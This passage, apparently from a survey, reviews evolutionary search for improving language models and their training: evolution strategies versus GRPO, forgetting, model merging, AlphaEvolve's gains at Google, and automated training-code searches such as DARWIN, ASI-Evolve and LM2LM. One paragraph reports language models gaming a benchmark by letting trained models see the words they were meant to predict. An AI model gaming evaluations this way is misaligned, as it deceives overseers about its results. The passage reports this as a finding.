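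Kaya and Hashemi then removed the need for pairs with LOO-ROLL, a variant that compares each copy's score with the average of all the others, so every evaluation can test a new direction. In the same running time, it beat EGGROLL on GSM8K by 2.9, 14.1 and 7.9 points for models of 1.7, 8 and 14 billion weights. On MATH-500, a harder set of problems, the gains were 12.2, 8.4 and 8.1 points. With the same number of evaluations, the two methods scored almost the same, so the advantage came from fitting in more updates. When training the largest model on MATH-500, LOO-ROLL completed an average of 523 updates in about 29 hours, and EGGROLL completed 200.

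### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

Later studies do not all confirm the large advantage that Qiu and colleagues reported. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same implementation and found GRPO slightly ahead on most tasks and far ahead on one. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-weight model on four tasks and found the evolution strategy ahead on all of them after 300 updates. Several of these studies used Countdown:

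| Study | Model | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.4% | 0.3% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Sarkar and colleagues | RWKV-7 1.5B | 35% | 23% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 78.6% | 74.5% |

The scores are comparable only within a row, because the studies used different models and budgets. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in the GRPO software, the settings or the tests may explain why their results conflict with the earlier ones. The studies show that evolution strategies can compete with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results can be checked mechanically, but they don't establish which method is better in general.

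The two methods also seem to improve models in different ways. Ba and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, giving both methods the same amount of computation and using 32 noisy copies for the evolution strategy. They then measured how often a model's single answer was correct and how often at least one of 16 or 32 answers was. GRPO brought larger average gains for single answers, while the evolution strategy did better with 16 or 32 attempts. In 15 of 18 comparisons among the models trained on GSM8K, the GRPO-trained model did worse than the original at both 16 and 32 attempts.

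Ba and colleagues attribute this partly to the diversity of the copies. Suppose two copies solve a problem with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5. One answer from each gives a 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% chance of at least one success. Two answers from a single model with the average probability, 0.3, give 51%. The population as a whole has this advantage, but the program keeps only the updated central model. The proof that the central model also benefits requires further conditions, so the experiments are better evidence. A loop that learns from its own successes could benefit from this diversity, because it gets no useful reward on problems it never solves.

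### Forgetting

An evolution strategy that improves a model at one task may make it worse at others. Abdi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on Countdown and tested it during training on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best level. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable when they trained with GRPO instead. The fitness function measured only Countdown performance, so getting worse at HellaSwag did not lower a model's fitness.

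After 500 updates, the evolution strategy had also moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to these large changes, which affected nearly all the weights. They tested forgetting on one model and one older ability, so their results show that it can happen but not how common it is.

Hoy and colleagues explain the large changes as a random walk. Most directions in the space of weights have little effect on the task, so the scores provide almost no guidance there and each update adds random noise. For d weights, T updates, a population of N and a step size α, this gives:

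squared distance from the starting weights = α² × d × T / N

The model had about 4 billion weights, the population was 30 and the step size was 0.00075. After 100 updates, the formula gives a distance of about 87, and the measured distance was 87.28. After four tasks and 400 updates, it gives 173, and the measured distance was 173.00. Nearly all the distance the evolution strategy covered was therefore noise. GRPO had moved the weights by only 1.84.

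The formula also suggests that using four times as many copies, or a quarter as many updates, would halve the drift. In line with this, Hoy and colleagues found that 300 updates per task badly damaged what the model had learned from earlier tasks, while 100 left it fairly stable. Even with 100 updates, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% over the four tasks, while it rose to 78.3% with GRPO. But on a test of following instructions, the evolution strategy gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

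How much a model's general abilities decline depends on the direction its weights move as well as the distance. When Hoy and colleagues moved the weights further along each method's direction, general abilities declined faster per unit of distance along GRPO's. Ba and colleagues argue that large changes need not cause forgetting. They found that the largest changes, a small share of the total, accounted for the gains on the task. With suitable training settings, the models largely kept their other abilities. They therefore attribute the earlier reports of forgetting to overfitting on small training sets.

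That explanation is plausible, since Abdi and colleagues used only 200 training examples per task. But they trained GRPO on equally few examples and saw no comparable loss, so a small training set cannot be the whole cause. Evolution strategies may be more sensitive to small training sets. *ESSAM*, another variant from 2026, addresses overfitting by searching for weights whose neighbours also perform well. The problem could be worse for a system that keeps retraining itself, because updates accumulate and each round may test only the latest task.

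### Merging existing models

Although the two methods had moved the weights by such different distances, Hoy and colleagues could mix the final models by averaging their weights in several proportions. The mixtures often performed as well as or better than either original. Developers call this model merging. It can combine the skills of models that different people have trained, but finding a good recipe by hand takes a lot of trial and error.

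Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, used evolutionary search to find recipes for merging models. They searched in two spaces. In the parameter space, a recipe specifies how to mix the models' weights. If two models have 32 layers each and the recipe has one proportion per layer, the search has to find only 32 numbers, even if the models have billions of weights. In the data flow space, a recipe leaves the weights unchanged and specifies which layers the data pass through and in what order. The program builds each merged model, scores it on sample tasks, and uses the scores to produce the next recipes. The search requires no gradient-based training.

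The main result was a Japanese-language model that could solve mathematics problems. The search assembled it from a Japanese model and models specialised in mathematics, and it outperformed some much larger models on Japanese benchmarks.

Merging resembles crossover in a genetic algorithm because it recombines what the parent models already have. Merged models also share their parents' weaknesses, and Akiba and colleagues report that some gave logically incoherent answers. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative to evolution, Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of the scores so far to choose the next candidate. This method found recipes of competitive quality with far fewer evaluations than evolution, especially when the search only had to set mixing proportions.

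## AlphaEvolve and the tuning of the computers that AI runs on

Evolutionary search can also improve the software that manages computers, so that a developer can train and run more models on the same machines. Engineers tried using evolutionary search this way on ordinary servers long before they had language models to help.

In 2001 IBM started a programme called autonomic computing, named after the autonomic nervous system, which controls heartbeat and breathing without conscious effort. IBM's researchers feared that large computer systems were becoming too complex for people to manage. They wanted systems that could configure themselves, repair themselves, optimise their own performance, and protect themselves against attacks and failures. People would set the policies, and a controller would repeatedly monitor the system, analyse the readings, plan a change and carry it out.

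### A genetic algorithm in the Linux kernel

Two engineers, Moilanen of IBM and Williams of Aurema, presented a system that optimised itself in this way at a Linux conference in 2005. Their paper, *Using genetic algorithms to autonomically tune the kernel*, describes a genetic algorithm that runs inside the Linux kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and shares out processor time, memory and disk access among programs.

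The algorithm tuned two schedulers. Zaphod, a CPU scheduler, decides which program runs next and for how long. The anticipatory I/O scheduler briefly delays disk requests in case another request for nearby data arrives, which would reduce disk head movement. Both have settings, such as the length of a time slice, whose best values depend on the workload. Each candidate was a set of values for these settings.

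The kernel tested the candidates one at a time on the running machine, applying each one's settings for a while and comparing the machine's performance counters before and after. For the disk, the counters recorded the number of completed operations, the amount of data moved and the time requests spent waiting. The kernel then ranked the candidates on each measure and added up the weighted ranks. In the CPU scheduler, for instance, total waiting time had three times the weight of waiting time for real-time programs. Among eight candidates, one that came last on the real-time measure (1 point) and second on total waiting time (7 points) would get 1 × 1 + 7 × 3 = 22 points from those two measures.

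The kernel then deleted the worse half of the population and replaced it with children. Each of a child's settings was a random value between its parents' values, so parents with time slices of 60 and 100 milliseconds might produce a child with a time slice of 70. If average fitness fell, the workload had probably changed, so the algorithm raised the mutation rate, up to a limit.

Moilanen and Williams compared their tuned kernel with a stock Linux 2.6.11 kernel on a server with two processors. Throughput on a Java benchmark rose by between 1.09% and 5.11%, depending on the load, and by 3.04% on average. The stock kernel did not use the Zaphod scheduler, so some of the gain may have come from changing the scheduler rather than from the tuning. The disk comparison used the same scheduler for both kernels. Disk performance improved by 8.72% on average across all workloads, and by 23.22% for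 random writes in blocks of 256 kilobytes. It fell by 0.74% for sequential reads, which the default settings already suited.

Moilanen and Williams attributed that loss to the search, since every poor candidate ran on a machine that was doing real work. They also advised against using the self-tuning CPU scheduler on desktop computers for the time being, because a bad candidate could make programs respond too slowly.

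### How AlphaEvolve works

The Linux experiment could change only the numbers that programmers had provided as settings. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, changes the code itself. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that the user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs each new version and returns one or more scores. The starting program has to run, but it can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

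1. It draws a parent program, and a few others to serve as inspiration, from a database of earlier programs and their scores.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and the user's instructions.
3. A language model responds with edits. Each one gives a passage of the parent program and the text that should replace it.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, and the evaluator runs and scores the new program.
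5. The new program enters the database with its scores, and later prompts can draw on it.

In an illustration from the paper, the program to improve trains an image classifier. The prompt contains an earlier version with 79.6% accuracy and the current one with 86.2%. The language model's response contains a statement that the network is small, and changes that enlarge it from three blocks of layers to six and add a term to the training rule that discourages large weights.

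Novikov and colleagues combined two language models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is fast, produced many candidates, while the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally produced higher-quality suggestions.

Evaluating the edits can take much more computing than writing them. Scoring one candidate may take seconds, or it may take around 100 hours of computing. At 100 hours each, a search through 1,000 candidates would need 100,000 hours. AlphaEvolve can reduce this by giving each candidate small, easy tests first and dropping the candidates that do badly. It can also run the tests for one candidate on many machines at once, so the next generation can start sooner.

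If the database returned only the best program, every new candidate would resemble it, and the search could get stuck. AlphaEvolve therefore borrows from two older methods, MAP-Elites and island models. MAP-Elites groups candidates by their features and keeps the best one in each group. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of such features, so a short program competes only with other short programs. Island models keep several populations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. Novikov and colleagues also found that scoring programs on several measures often improved results on the one measure they cared about. This may be because programs that do well on different measures work in different ways, which gives the language model more varied examples.

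### Language models as a source of mutations

Most random edits would stop a Python program from running, just as they break the ordinary machine code that Ray avoided in Tierra. Before language models, researchers who evolved programs had to write mutation and crossover rules by hand, and such rules can easily miss what matters in a particular field. A language model has learned which changes make sense by training on a large amount of existing code, and it can take the scores of earlier attempts into account.

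In one mathematical search, AlphaEvolve evolved a program that looked for ways to multiply small matrices with as few multiplications of individual numbers as possible. The method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49 for two 4 by 4 matrices. After 15 mutations, the program included a new training rule with a setting called weight decay, and a new line elsewhere in the file that gave the range of values to try for that setting. The program would have crashed with only the new rule, and the range would have had no effect by itself. A random search would have to make both changes at once, whereas a language model can write them as a single edit.

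The evolved program found a method that uses 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The evaluator rounded the numbers in each proposed method to the nearest whole or half before checking it, so a method that was only approximately correct could not pass.

AlphaEvolve's forerunner was FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It also used a language model to propose programs and an automatic evaluator to score them, but on a smaller scale. Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows:

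| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Candidates needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to score a candidate | At most 20 minutes on one CPU | Hours, on many accelerators |
| Information in the prompt | Earlier solutions | Earlier solutions, scores and background material |
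| Effect of a stronger language model | None | Better results |

To find out which components mattered, Novikov and colleagues removed them one at a time and ran each version three times on the matrix problem and a sphere-packing problem. One version gave the language model the same starting program every time, so no candidate could build on another. It did worse than the full system for the same amount of computing, as did versions with less information in the prompt or with only a small language model.

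Repeatedly editing the starting program is a weak baseline, however. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), an independent paper, challenges how much evolution contributes. If its conclusion is right, the language model and the evaluator account for most of the performance, and a developer could get similar results with a simpler search.

### What AlphaEvolve saved Google

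Google has used AlphaEvolve on several parts of the system that trains and runs its models. In this work, a kernel is a small program that carries out one calculation on a chip. Google's own staff made all the measurements.

| Part | Baseline | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling in data centres | The scoring rule then in use | 0.7% of all computing resources recovered |
| A matrix-multiplication kernel for training Gemini | A rule designed by experts | 23% faster on average |
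| Gemini training as a whole | Training with the experts' rule | 1% less time |
| A kernel for FlashAttention, used to run a transformer model on GPUs | Code already optimised by a compiler | 32% faster |
| An arithmetic circuit in a TPU, Google's AI chip | An already optimised design | Unnecessary bits removed, with no figure for the saving |

The scheduling result is the easiest to follow in detail, because the whole rule fits in a few lines. A system called Borg assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. If a job takes all of a machine's free memory and leaves half its processors idle, no other job can use those processors, and engineers call them stranded. AlphaEvolve's rule gives every suitable machine a score, and Borg generally prefers the highest. If c is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory, the rule is:

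score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5, and it scores −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. Machine B has 8 processors and 8 gigabytes free, so c is 0.25 and m is 1, and it scores −(0.25 + 1 + 4 + 0.25) = −5.5. The job goes to machine A, which still has 2 processors and 8 gigabytes free for another job. On machine B, the job would have stranded 6 processors with no free memory. The last two terms account for most of the difference between the scores, because their sum is lowest when a job takes equal shares of both resources.

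Google's engineers scored candidate rules in a simulator built on past records of jobs and machines, so unlike in the Linux experiment, poor candidates did not slow down real work. They then tested the winning rule on recent records that the search had not used, installed it throughout Google's data centres, and measured the 0.7% there. This is stronger evidence than a benchmark alone, although nobody outside Google can repeat the measurement. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), added that the rule had been running for over a year. Google chose AlphaEvolve's rule over a scheduler trained by deep reinforcement learning because the rule performed better and engineers could read, predict and debug it.

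The kernel divides a large matrix multiplication into tiles small enough for the chip's fast memory. The best tile size depends on the chip and on the shapes of the matrices. Google's engineers collected the shapes that the kernel's users needed, had AlphaEvolve optimise the running time on half of them, and kept the other half for testing. AlphaEvolve's new rule changed only the division into tiles, so the result of each multiplication stayed the same. It did not use the 48-multiplication method.

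A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that shortened the whole training run by 1%, the kernel must have accounted for about 5% of the run, so speeding it up could have saved at most about 5%. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve also cut the engineers' optimisation work from several months to days, though the public announcement gives the original time as weeks.

AlphaEvolve edited compiler-generated code for FlashAttention, a widely used way of computing the attention step in transformers. People rarely edit such code by hand. AlphaEvolve also made the code that prepares the kernel's inputs and processes its outputs 15% faster. The evaluator compared every edit with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

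The chip result is the weakest of the five. TPU designers confirmed that AlphaEvolve's rewrite was correct and included it in an upcoming chip. But the software that turns a chip's description into a circuit independently found the same simplification, so the chip might have been the same without AlphaEvolve.

### Later reports and open versions

A year later, in the progress report *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google DeepMind called the system a regular tool for designing its next TPUs. The company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, described one circuit as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the chip, but he gave no figure for the saving. If this is the circuit from 2025, his description is hard to reconcile with the earlier account of a simple rewrite that other software had also found.

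According to the same report, AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a cache, a task that had previously taken people months. In Spanner, Google's database, it cut the data written to storage for each request by 20%. It also led to compiler changes that make software nearly 9% smaller. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. Google DeepMind gives neither the test conditions nor a precise baseline for these results, so they are weaker evidence than the scheduling and kernel figures.

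Google has turned AlphaEvolve into a product. It announced a private preview in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*) and opened it to all Google Cloud customers in July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*).

Other researchers have built open versions of AlphaEvolve, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems, though the comparison did not control for computing budgets or language models. With equal budgets and matching configurations, CodeEvolve beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on 6 of 9 problems. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) builds on OpenEvolve to study how many ones a grid can hold without containing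 certain patterns.

This work shows that the method does not depend on Google's software or models, but it doesn't test the savings in Google's data centres, which depend on Google's machines and workloads. Meta applies similar ideas in KernelEvolve, which writes kernels for its various chips. *Autopoiesis* (2026) proposes a self-evolving system for serving language models as conditions change, which is similar to the Linux experiment's aim of following a changing workload.

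### How far the loop closes

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, and it has made Gemini cheaper to train. Novikov and colleagues describe this as Gemini optimising its own training process. The process would sustain itself only if the savings led to a better Gemini, and that Gemini made AlphaEvolve better at finding further savings.

There is some evidence that a better model improves AlphaEvolve, since the version with only a small language model did worse. The evidence that AlphaEvolve leads to a better Gemini is much weaker. A 1% saving in training time allows about 1% more training on the same machines in the same time, and Novikov and colleagues do not report that any Gemini model became more capable as a result. Savings of this size would also add up slowly. If ten successive models each reduced training time by 1%, the total reduction would be 9.6%, and each new 1% would probably be harder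 to find as engineers used up the easy gains. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that feedback to the next version of AlphaEvolve takes months.

The AlphaEvolve white paper suggests a more direct route, which is to train the next Gemini models to reproduce what AlphaEvolve achieves with a long search. A model trained this way could start the next search from a higher level. The paper reports no experiment testing this idea.

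AlphaEvolve modifies one part of its own procedure. The language model can suggest instructions for later prompts, and AlphaEvolve evolves these alongside the programs, in a separate database. Turning this off made the matrix search less effective, so the system gets better at proposing changes within a single search. But the language models' weights stay fixed, and so does the code that runs the loop, unlike in agents that edit their own code.

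Between searches, people also decide whether to use the result, choose the next problem and write its evaluator. Writing the evaluator can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. Some problems have no automatic evaluator, which Novikov and colleagues name as the system's main limitation.

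Google's engineers also restricted what a bad candidate could do. It could waste time, but the scheduling rule could only rank machines that Borg had already identified as suitable for the job, and the tiling rule could not change the result of a multiplication. Such restrictions are harder to impose when the code being evolved determines how a model learns, because any change to it may affect what the model can do.

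AlphaEvolve does not control the computing power it saves. The 0.7% that its scheduling rule recovers is available for any job in Google's data centres, and Google decides how much of it to use for further AlphaEvolve searches. In Tierra, by contrast, a hyper-parasite used the processor time it captured to make more copies of itself.

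## DARWIN, ASI-Evolve and the search for better training code

AlphaEvolve made Gemini cheaper to train. A search that changes the training code itself could also make a model more capable, but it takes a lot of computing power because every candidate needs a training run. Published examples range from a one-person project that ran for 19 minutes to a campaign that used GPU clusters for several weeks.

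### DARWIN

In *DARWIN*, Jiang (2026) describes a genetic algorithm whose candidates are versions of nanoGPT, a short program for training small language models. The models had six layers and were trained on the works of Shakespeare. The search ran for five generations of ten candidates each, with four surviving from each generation.

A script divides each candidate's code into pieces, such as single functions. Each piece has a 0.3 probability of being sent to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a request for an improved version. The prompt includes summaries of the other pieces and a record of earlier changes and their results. GPT-4o-mini is not allowed to change the evaluation scripts. DARWIN then trains a model with the changed code and scores it. If the code crashes, GPT-4o-mini gets one chance to repair it, and DARWIN drops the candidate if it fails again.

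DARWIN's abstract describes GPT models that rewrite one another's training code. In the experiment, however, the models being trained could only imitate Shakespeare, and GPT-4o-mini wrote all the code changes. Its weights stayed fixed, so even a successful search would not have made DARWIN better at finding further improvements.

GPT-4o-mini could not add a dataset or install a library by itself, so DARWIN provides a file, model_requests.txt, where the model can write requests for data, scripts, software libraries or a different folder structure. A person can read the file between generations and decide on each request. A second file, model_suggestions.txt, lists the changes the person has made and can also contain advice. Its contents become part of the model's later prompts.

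This is the lowest degree of autonomy over resources, because the system asks a person for them. A bad request does no harm unless somebody approves it, but the search may have to wait for an answer. Jiang gives no example of a request. The paper's section on requests contains a note about code changes instead, so the experiment does not show whether GPT-4o-mini would have asked for anything useful.

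The main score was perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 38 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 38 equally likely options. The unmodified code scored 38.50.

| Generation | Best perplexity | Average perplexity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.05 | 38.32 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 38.29 | 38.48 | 0.12 |
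| 2 | 38.68 | 38.93 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 37.70 | 38.38 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 38.57 | 38.80 | 0.18 |

The 2.07% improvement Jiang reports comes from a single model in generation 3, which scored 37.70. Selection should have passed that model's code on, yet the best score in the next generation was slightly worse than the baseline. Either new mutations spoiled the code or the 37.70 was partly luck. The averages did not improve either, and the last was worse than the first.

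Chance could explain the record. If ten scores follow a bell curve, the best will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations better than the mean. For generation 3, that expected best is 37.56, so a score of 37.70 is unremarkable.

The paper also contradicts itself about hardware use. Its measure is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that training actually uses. The abstract claims an improvement of 1.26%, but the text reports a fall of 1.26%, from 0.397 to 0.392, and the table of generations gives a best value of 0.41. Of 48 training runs, 18 failed, and GPT-4o-mini repaired only three of them. (The text gives the total as 50, but the stated error rate of 37.5% fits 48.)

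Some of the changes could not have helped the models learn. In the note printed in the paper, GPT-4o-mini reports loading the data with fewer calls and creating a list of losses directly on the GPU, but these changes could at most save time. Jiang concludes that the changes brought no significant improvement, and points out that the task was simple and the code already well optimised.

### Searching through research ideas

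Stronger models and more computing power have produced clearer gains. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave language models two tasks. One was to start from GRPO and improve the code that trains a 1.5-billion-weight model to solve mathematics problems. The other was to improve nanoGPT code so that a 124-million-weight model would reach a given error level sooner.

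The candidates are ideas in ordinary English. For each idea, a language model writes ten versions of the necessary code change and may revise them twice. The system takes the first version that fits the existing code, finds a free GPU, trains a model and returns its score. All the ideas in the first batch are new. Half of the next batch are variants, for which the system gives the language model ideas that beat the baseline and instructs it to combine their strengths. For the other half, the system gives it a random sample of earlier ideas and instructs it to propose something different. The share of variants grows in later batches.

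On the mathematics task, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%. It found that a simpler training rule worked better there than GRPO. The simpler rule leaves out clipping, a limit on how much a single update can change the model's behaviour. The rest of the improvement came from careful tuning of the settings. The best Stanford student given the same task as a course assignment reached 68.8%.

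The 69.4% is probably a little too high, because it is the best accuracy at any point in a training run, measured on the same problems that guided the search. That could easily explain the 0.6-point lead over the best student, but it could hardly explain the 21-point gain over the baseline.

On the nanoGPT task, Claude Opus 4.5 reduced the training time from a weak starting point of 35.9 minutes to 19.7 minutes. People competing on a public leaderboard had already reached 2.1 minutes.

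Evolution produced only part of these gains. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed 50 independent ideas for the mathematics task, the best one reached 60.4%. But on the nanoGPT task, with GPT-5 as the language model and the same number of ideas, evolutionary search clearly beat independent sampling, so the results of earlier ideas helped the model find better ones, at least on that task. Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving as the search went on, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 soon levelled off.

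During development, language models several times changed the attention mechanism in a way that let the trained model see the words it was supposed to predict. This lowered the measured error without improving the model. Si and colleagues stopped this specification gaming by having the final test reveal the text one word-piece at a time.

They also tried reinforcement learning, using the scores as rewards to train a 30-billion-weight model to propose better ideas. This improved the model's average idea but not its best one, because the model settled on a few simple changes that were easy to implement. The best idea matters more than the average in research, since one good recipe is enough.

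Yang (2026) includes these experiments in the dissertation *Continually Self-Improving AI* and points out that they did not test whether the recipes work for larger models or other data. Yang says the method makes up for lower quality with quantity, since human researchers have better ideas but AI systems can try many more.

### ASI-Evolve and larger models

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gains persist in larger models. Its main search was for a faster kind of attention. In a standard transformer, the computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length quadruples the computation. With linear attention, the computation only doubles. The baseline was DeltaNet, a linear attention design by human researchers.

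ASI-Evolve started with about 150 notes on 100 research papers. In each round, a language model reads some of these notes and the reports on earlier experiments, then writes a new design. One agent checks that the design follows the rules, such as not using future words, and another repairs code that crashes. After training and testing, another component summarizes the logs in a report for later rounds.

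The search ran for 1,773 rounds. Each evaluation took hours of GPU time, so the system first trained small models with about 20 million weights. Each score combined test results with a language model's rating of the design's complexity, efficiency and originality. Promising designs advanced to models with 340 million weights, and 105 of them beat DeltaNet at that size. Xu and colleagues then trained five designs with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens (pieces of text).

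| Design | Tests used in the search | Held-out tests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet, by people | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Mamba2, by people | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet, by ASI-Evolve | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| HierGateNet, by ASI-Evolve | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 |

The best design overall, FusionGatedFIRNet, beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points. Xu and colleagues call this nearly three times the recent human gain, referring to Mamba2's 0.34 points. But most of the advantage came from tests that had guided the search. FusionGatedFIRNet led by 1.52 points on those tests and by only 0.25 on the held-out tests. HierGateNet led by 0.66 on the held-out tests, while another of the five designs fell slightly below DeltaNet. The designs may also run more slowly than human ones in practice, since ASI-Evolve did not write optimised code for the chips.

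Xu and colleagues classed only 6.6% of the 105 successful designs as novel. They traced 44.8% to lessons from the system's own experiments and the rest, nearly half, to the notes on human research.

ASI-Evolve also searched for ways to clean training data and for learning rules to replace GRPO. Its cleaning rules raised the average score of a 3-billion-weight model on 18 benchmarks from 40.17 to 44.13. The same amount of training on DCLM, an established dataset, gave a score of 42.42. The search for learning rules ran for 300 rounds and found ten that beat GRPO on a 4-billion-weight model. Only three brought significant gains across all the test areas on a 14-billion-weight model. The best rule raised the score on one mathematics competition from 67.5% to 80.0%. All the reported scores on that test are multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests that it has 40 problems and that the gain was five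 problems.

### A-Evolve-Training

Testing ideas on small models takes little computing power, but the best training recipe for a small model may not suit a large one. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) ran a search directly on Nemotron 3 Nano, a model with 30 billion weights. The task was a public competition, run by the chip company Nvidia, to train this model to solve logic puzzles.

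In each of four rounds, eight identical agents started from the same training code, which people had written and checked. One agent ran this code unchanged to measure noise. The other seven each tested a different kind of change, such as the mix of data or the training schedule. They edited the code, ran the training, fixed errors and reported the results. Another agent then rewrote the instructions for the next round.

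The agents pass on what they have learned only through the written instructions, which include recommended settings and a list of dead ends. Unlike in a genetic algorithm, winning code does not replace the starting code. In an earlier design, separate agents for data, training and evaluation built on one another's unfinished work. Shi and colleagues say this design failed because unintended differences accumulated and made results impossible to compare.

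| Round | Internal test | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The final model placed eighth among roughly 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026. The top human entry scored 0.87. Shi and colleagues call the leaderboard score held-out, but the agents used the leaderboard after every round to choose their next experiments, so it was not a fully independent check.

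In round 3, the agents raised the score on equation puzzles, the weakest category, from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The internal score rose sharply, but the leaderboard score barely changed. So the instructions for round 4 told the agents to distrust internal gains and look for changes that would improve the leaderboard score, even if the internal score fell.

Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery, because the system changed what it counted as evidence. But people had already written the relevant rule into the fixed orders of the agent that revised the instructions. That agent had to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and watch for a gap between the two scores. The system did detect that the rule applied and acted on it, which is useful when optimisation has made a test misleading, but it needed an outside score to detect the gap.

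The campaign took several weeks on clusters of Nvidia H200 GPUs. Shi and colleagues estimate that one experiment at this scale costs about a thousand times as much as one with a model like the smallest GPT-2. They have not repeated the campaign. They also applied the system to models with 120 and 550 billion weights, but they had no human results for comparison, so these runs show only that the system works at that scale.

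Other groups have reported similar systems. *EvoTrainer* (2026) also lets the search revise the tools it uses to diagnose training runs, and reports a result 4.39 points above a human-designed recipe on the SWE-9B task. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes agents that improved three public training recipes without human help during the search. These agents did have specialised roles, so the failure at Amazon may have been due to how its agents shared unfinished work.

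### Predicting results instead of measuring them

Rewarding a model for every successful proposal could teach it to do better research, but the training runs needed to test the proposals would cost too much. In an example from *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), training a model with 486 million weights on 8 billion tokens takes about 45 hours on an Nvidia B200 GPU. Reinforcement learning might need results for 25,600 proposals, which would take 1,152,000 GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million.

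Their system, LM2LM, replaces most of these runs with predictions. It trains Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-weight model, to propose changes to the design and training of other language models. A second model, GPT-6 Sol, uses the records of real experiments to predict how much each proposal would reduce the error, and this prediction determines Qwen's reward. LM2LM starts with 100 real results and pauses training three times to run the proposals with the largest predicted reductions, bringing the total to 200.

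These checks deliberately target the highest predictions, because reinforcement learning produces more of whatever the predictor rates highly, including its mistakes. In one case, GPT-6 Sol predicted that a change to a model's optimiser would help, but it did harm. Without new results to correct the prediction, this type of change grew from 30% to 79% of the proposals for that family of models, then fell to 8% after the first round of real checks.

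The checks also kept the overall ranking useful. Without them, the predictor's accuracy in choosing the better of two proposals fell from 72% to 37% over 128 training steps, which is worse than chance. With them, it was still 61%.

Lin and colleagues then ran real experiments on tasks that LM2LM had not trained on. For ordinary language models, which write one token after another, its proposals reduced the error by an average of 17.06 thousandths of a bit per byte of text. GPT-6 Sol's own proposals, made with 300 real results to consult, reduced it by 6.15. Before training, Qwen3.8-27B's proposals had made models worse on average. Even after training, 39% of its proposals made models worse, so a developer would still need to test each one.

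LM2LM's experiments and predictions cost $40,100, 33% less than the $60,000 for the 300 results that GPT-6 Sol consulted. Lin and colleagues emphasise this saving, but training Qwen3.8-27B brought the total to $56,100, which reduced the saving to about 6%. LM2LM's better proposals are a clearer advantage.

Of the searches described here, LM2LM comes closest to recursive improvement, because it makes a model better at improving models. It is still not fully recursive, because Lin and colleagues tested the proposals by training separate models from scratch rather than by producing a better successor to Qwen3.8-27B.

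### The laboratories' own figures

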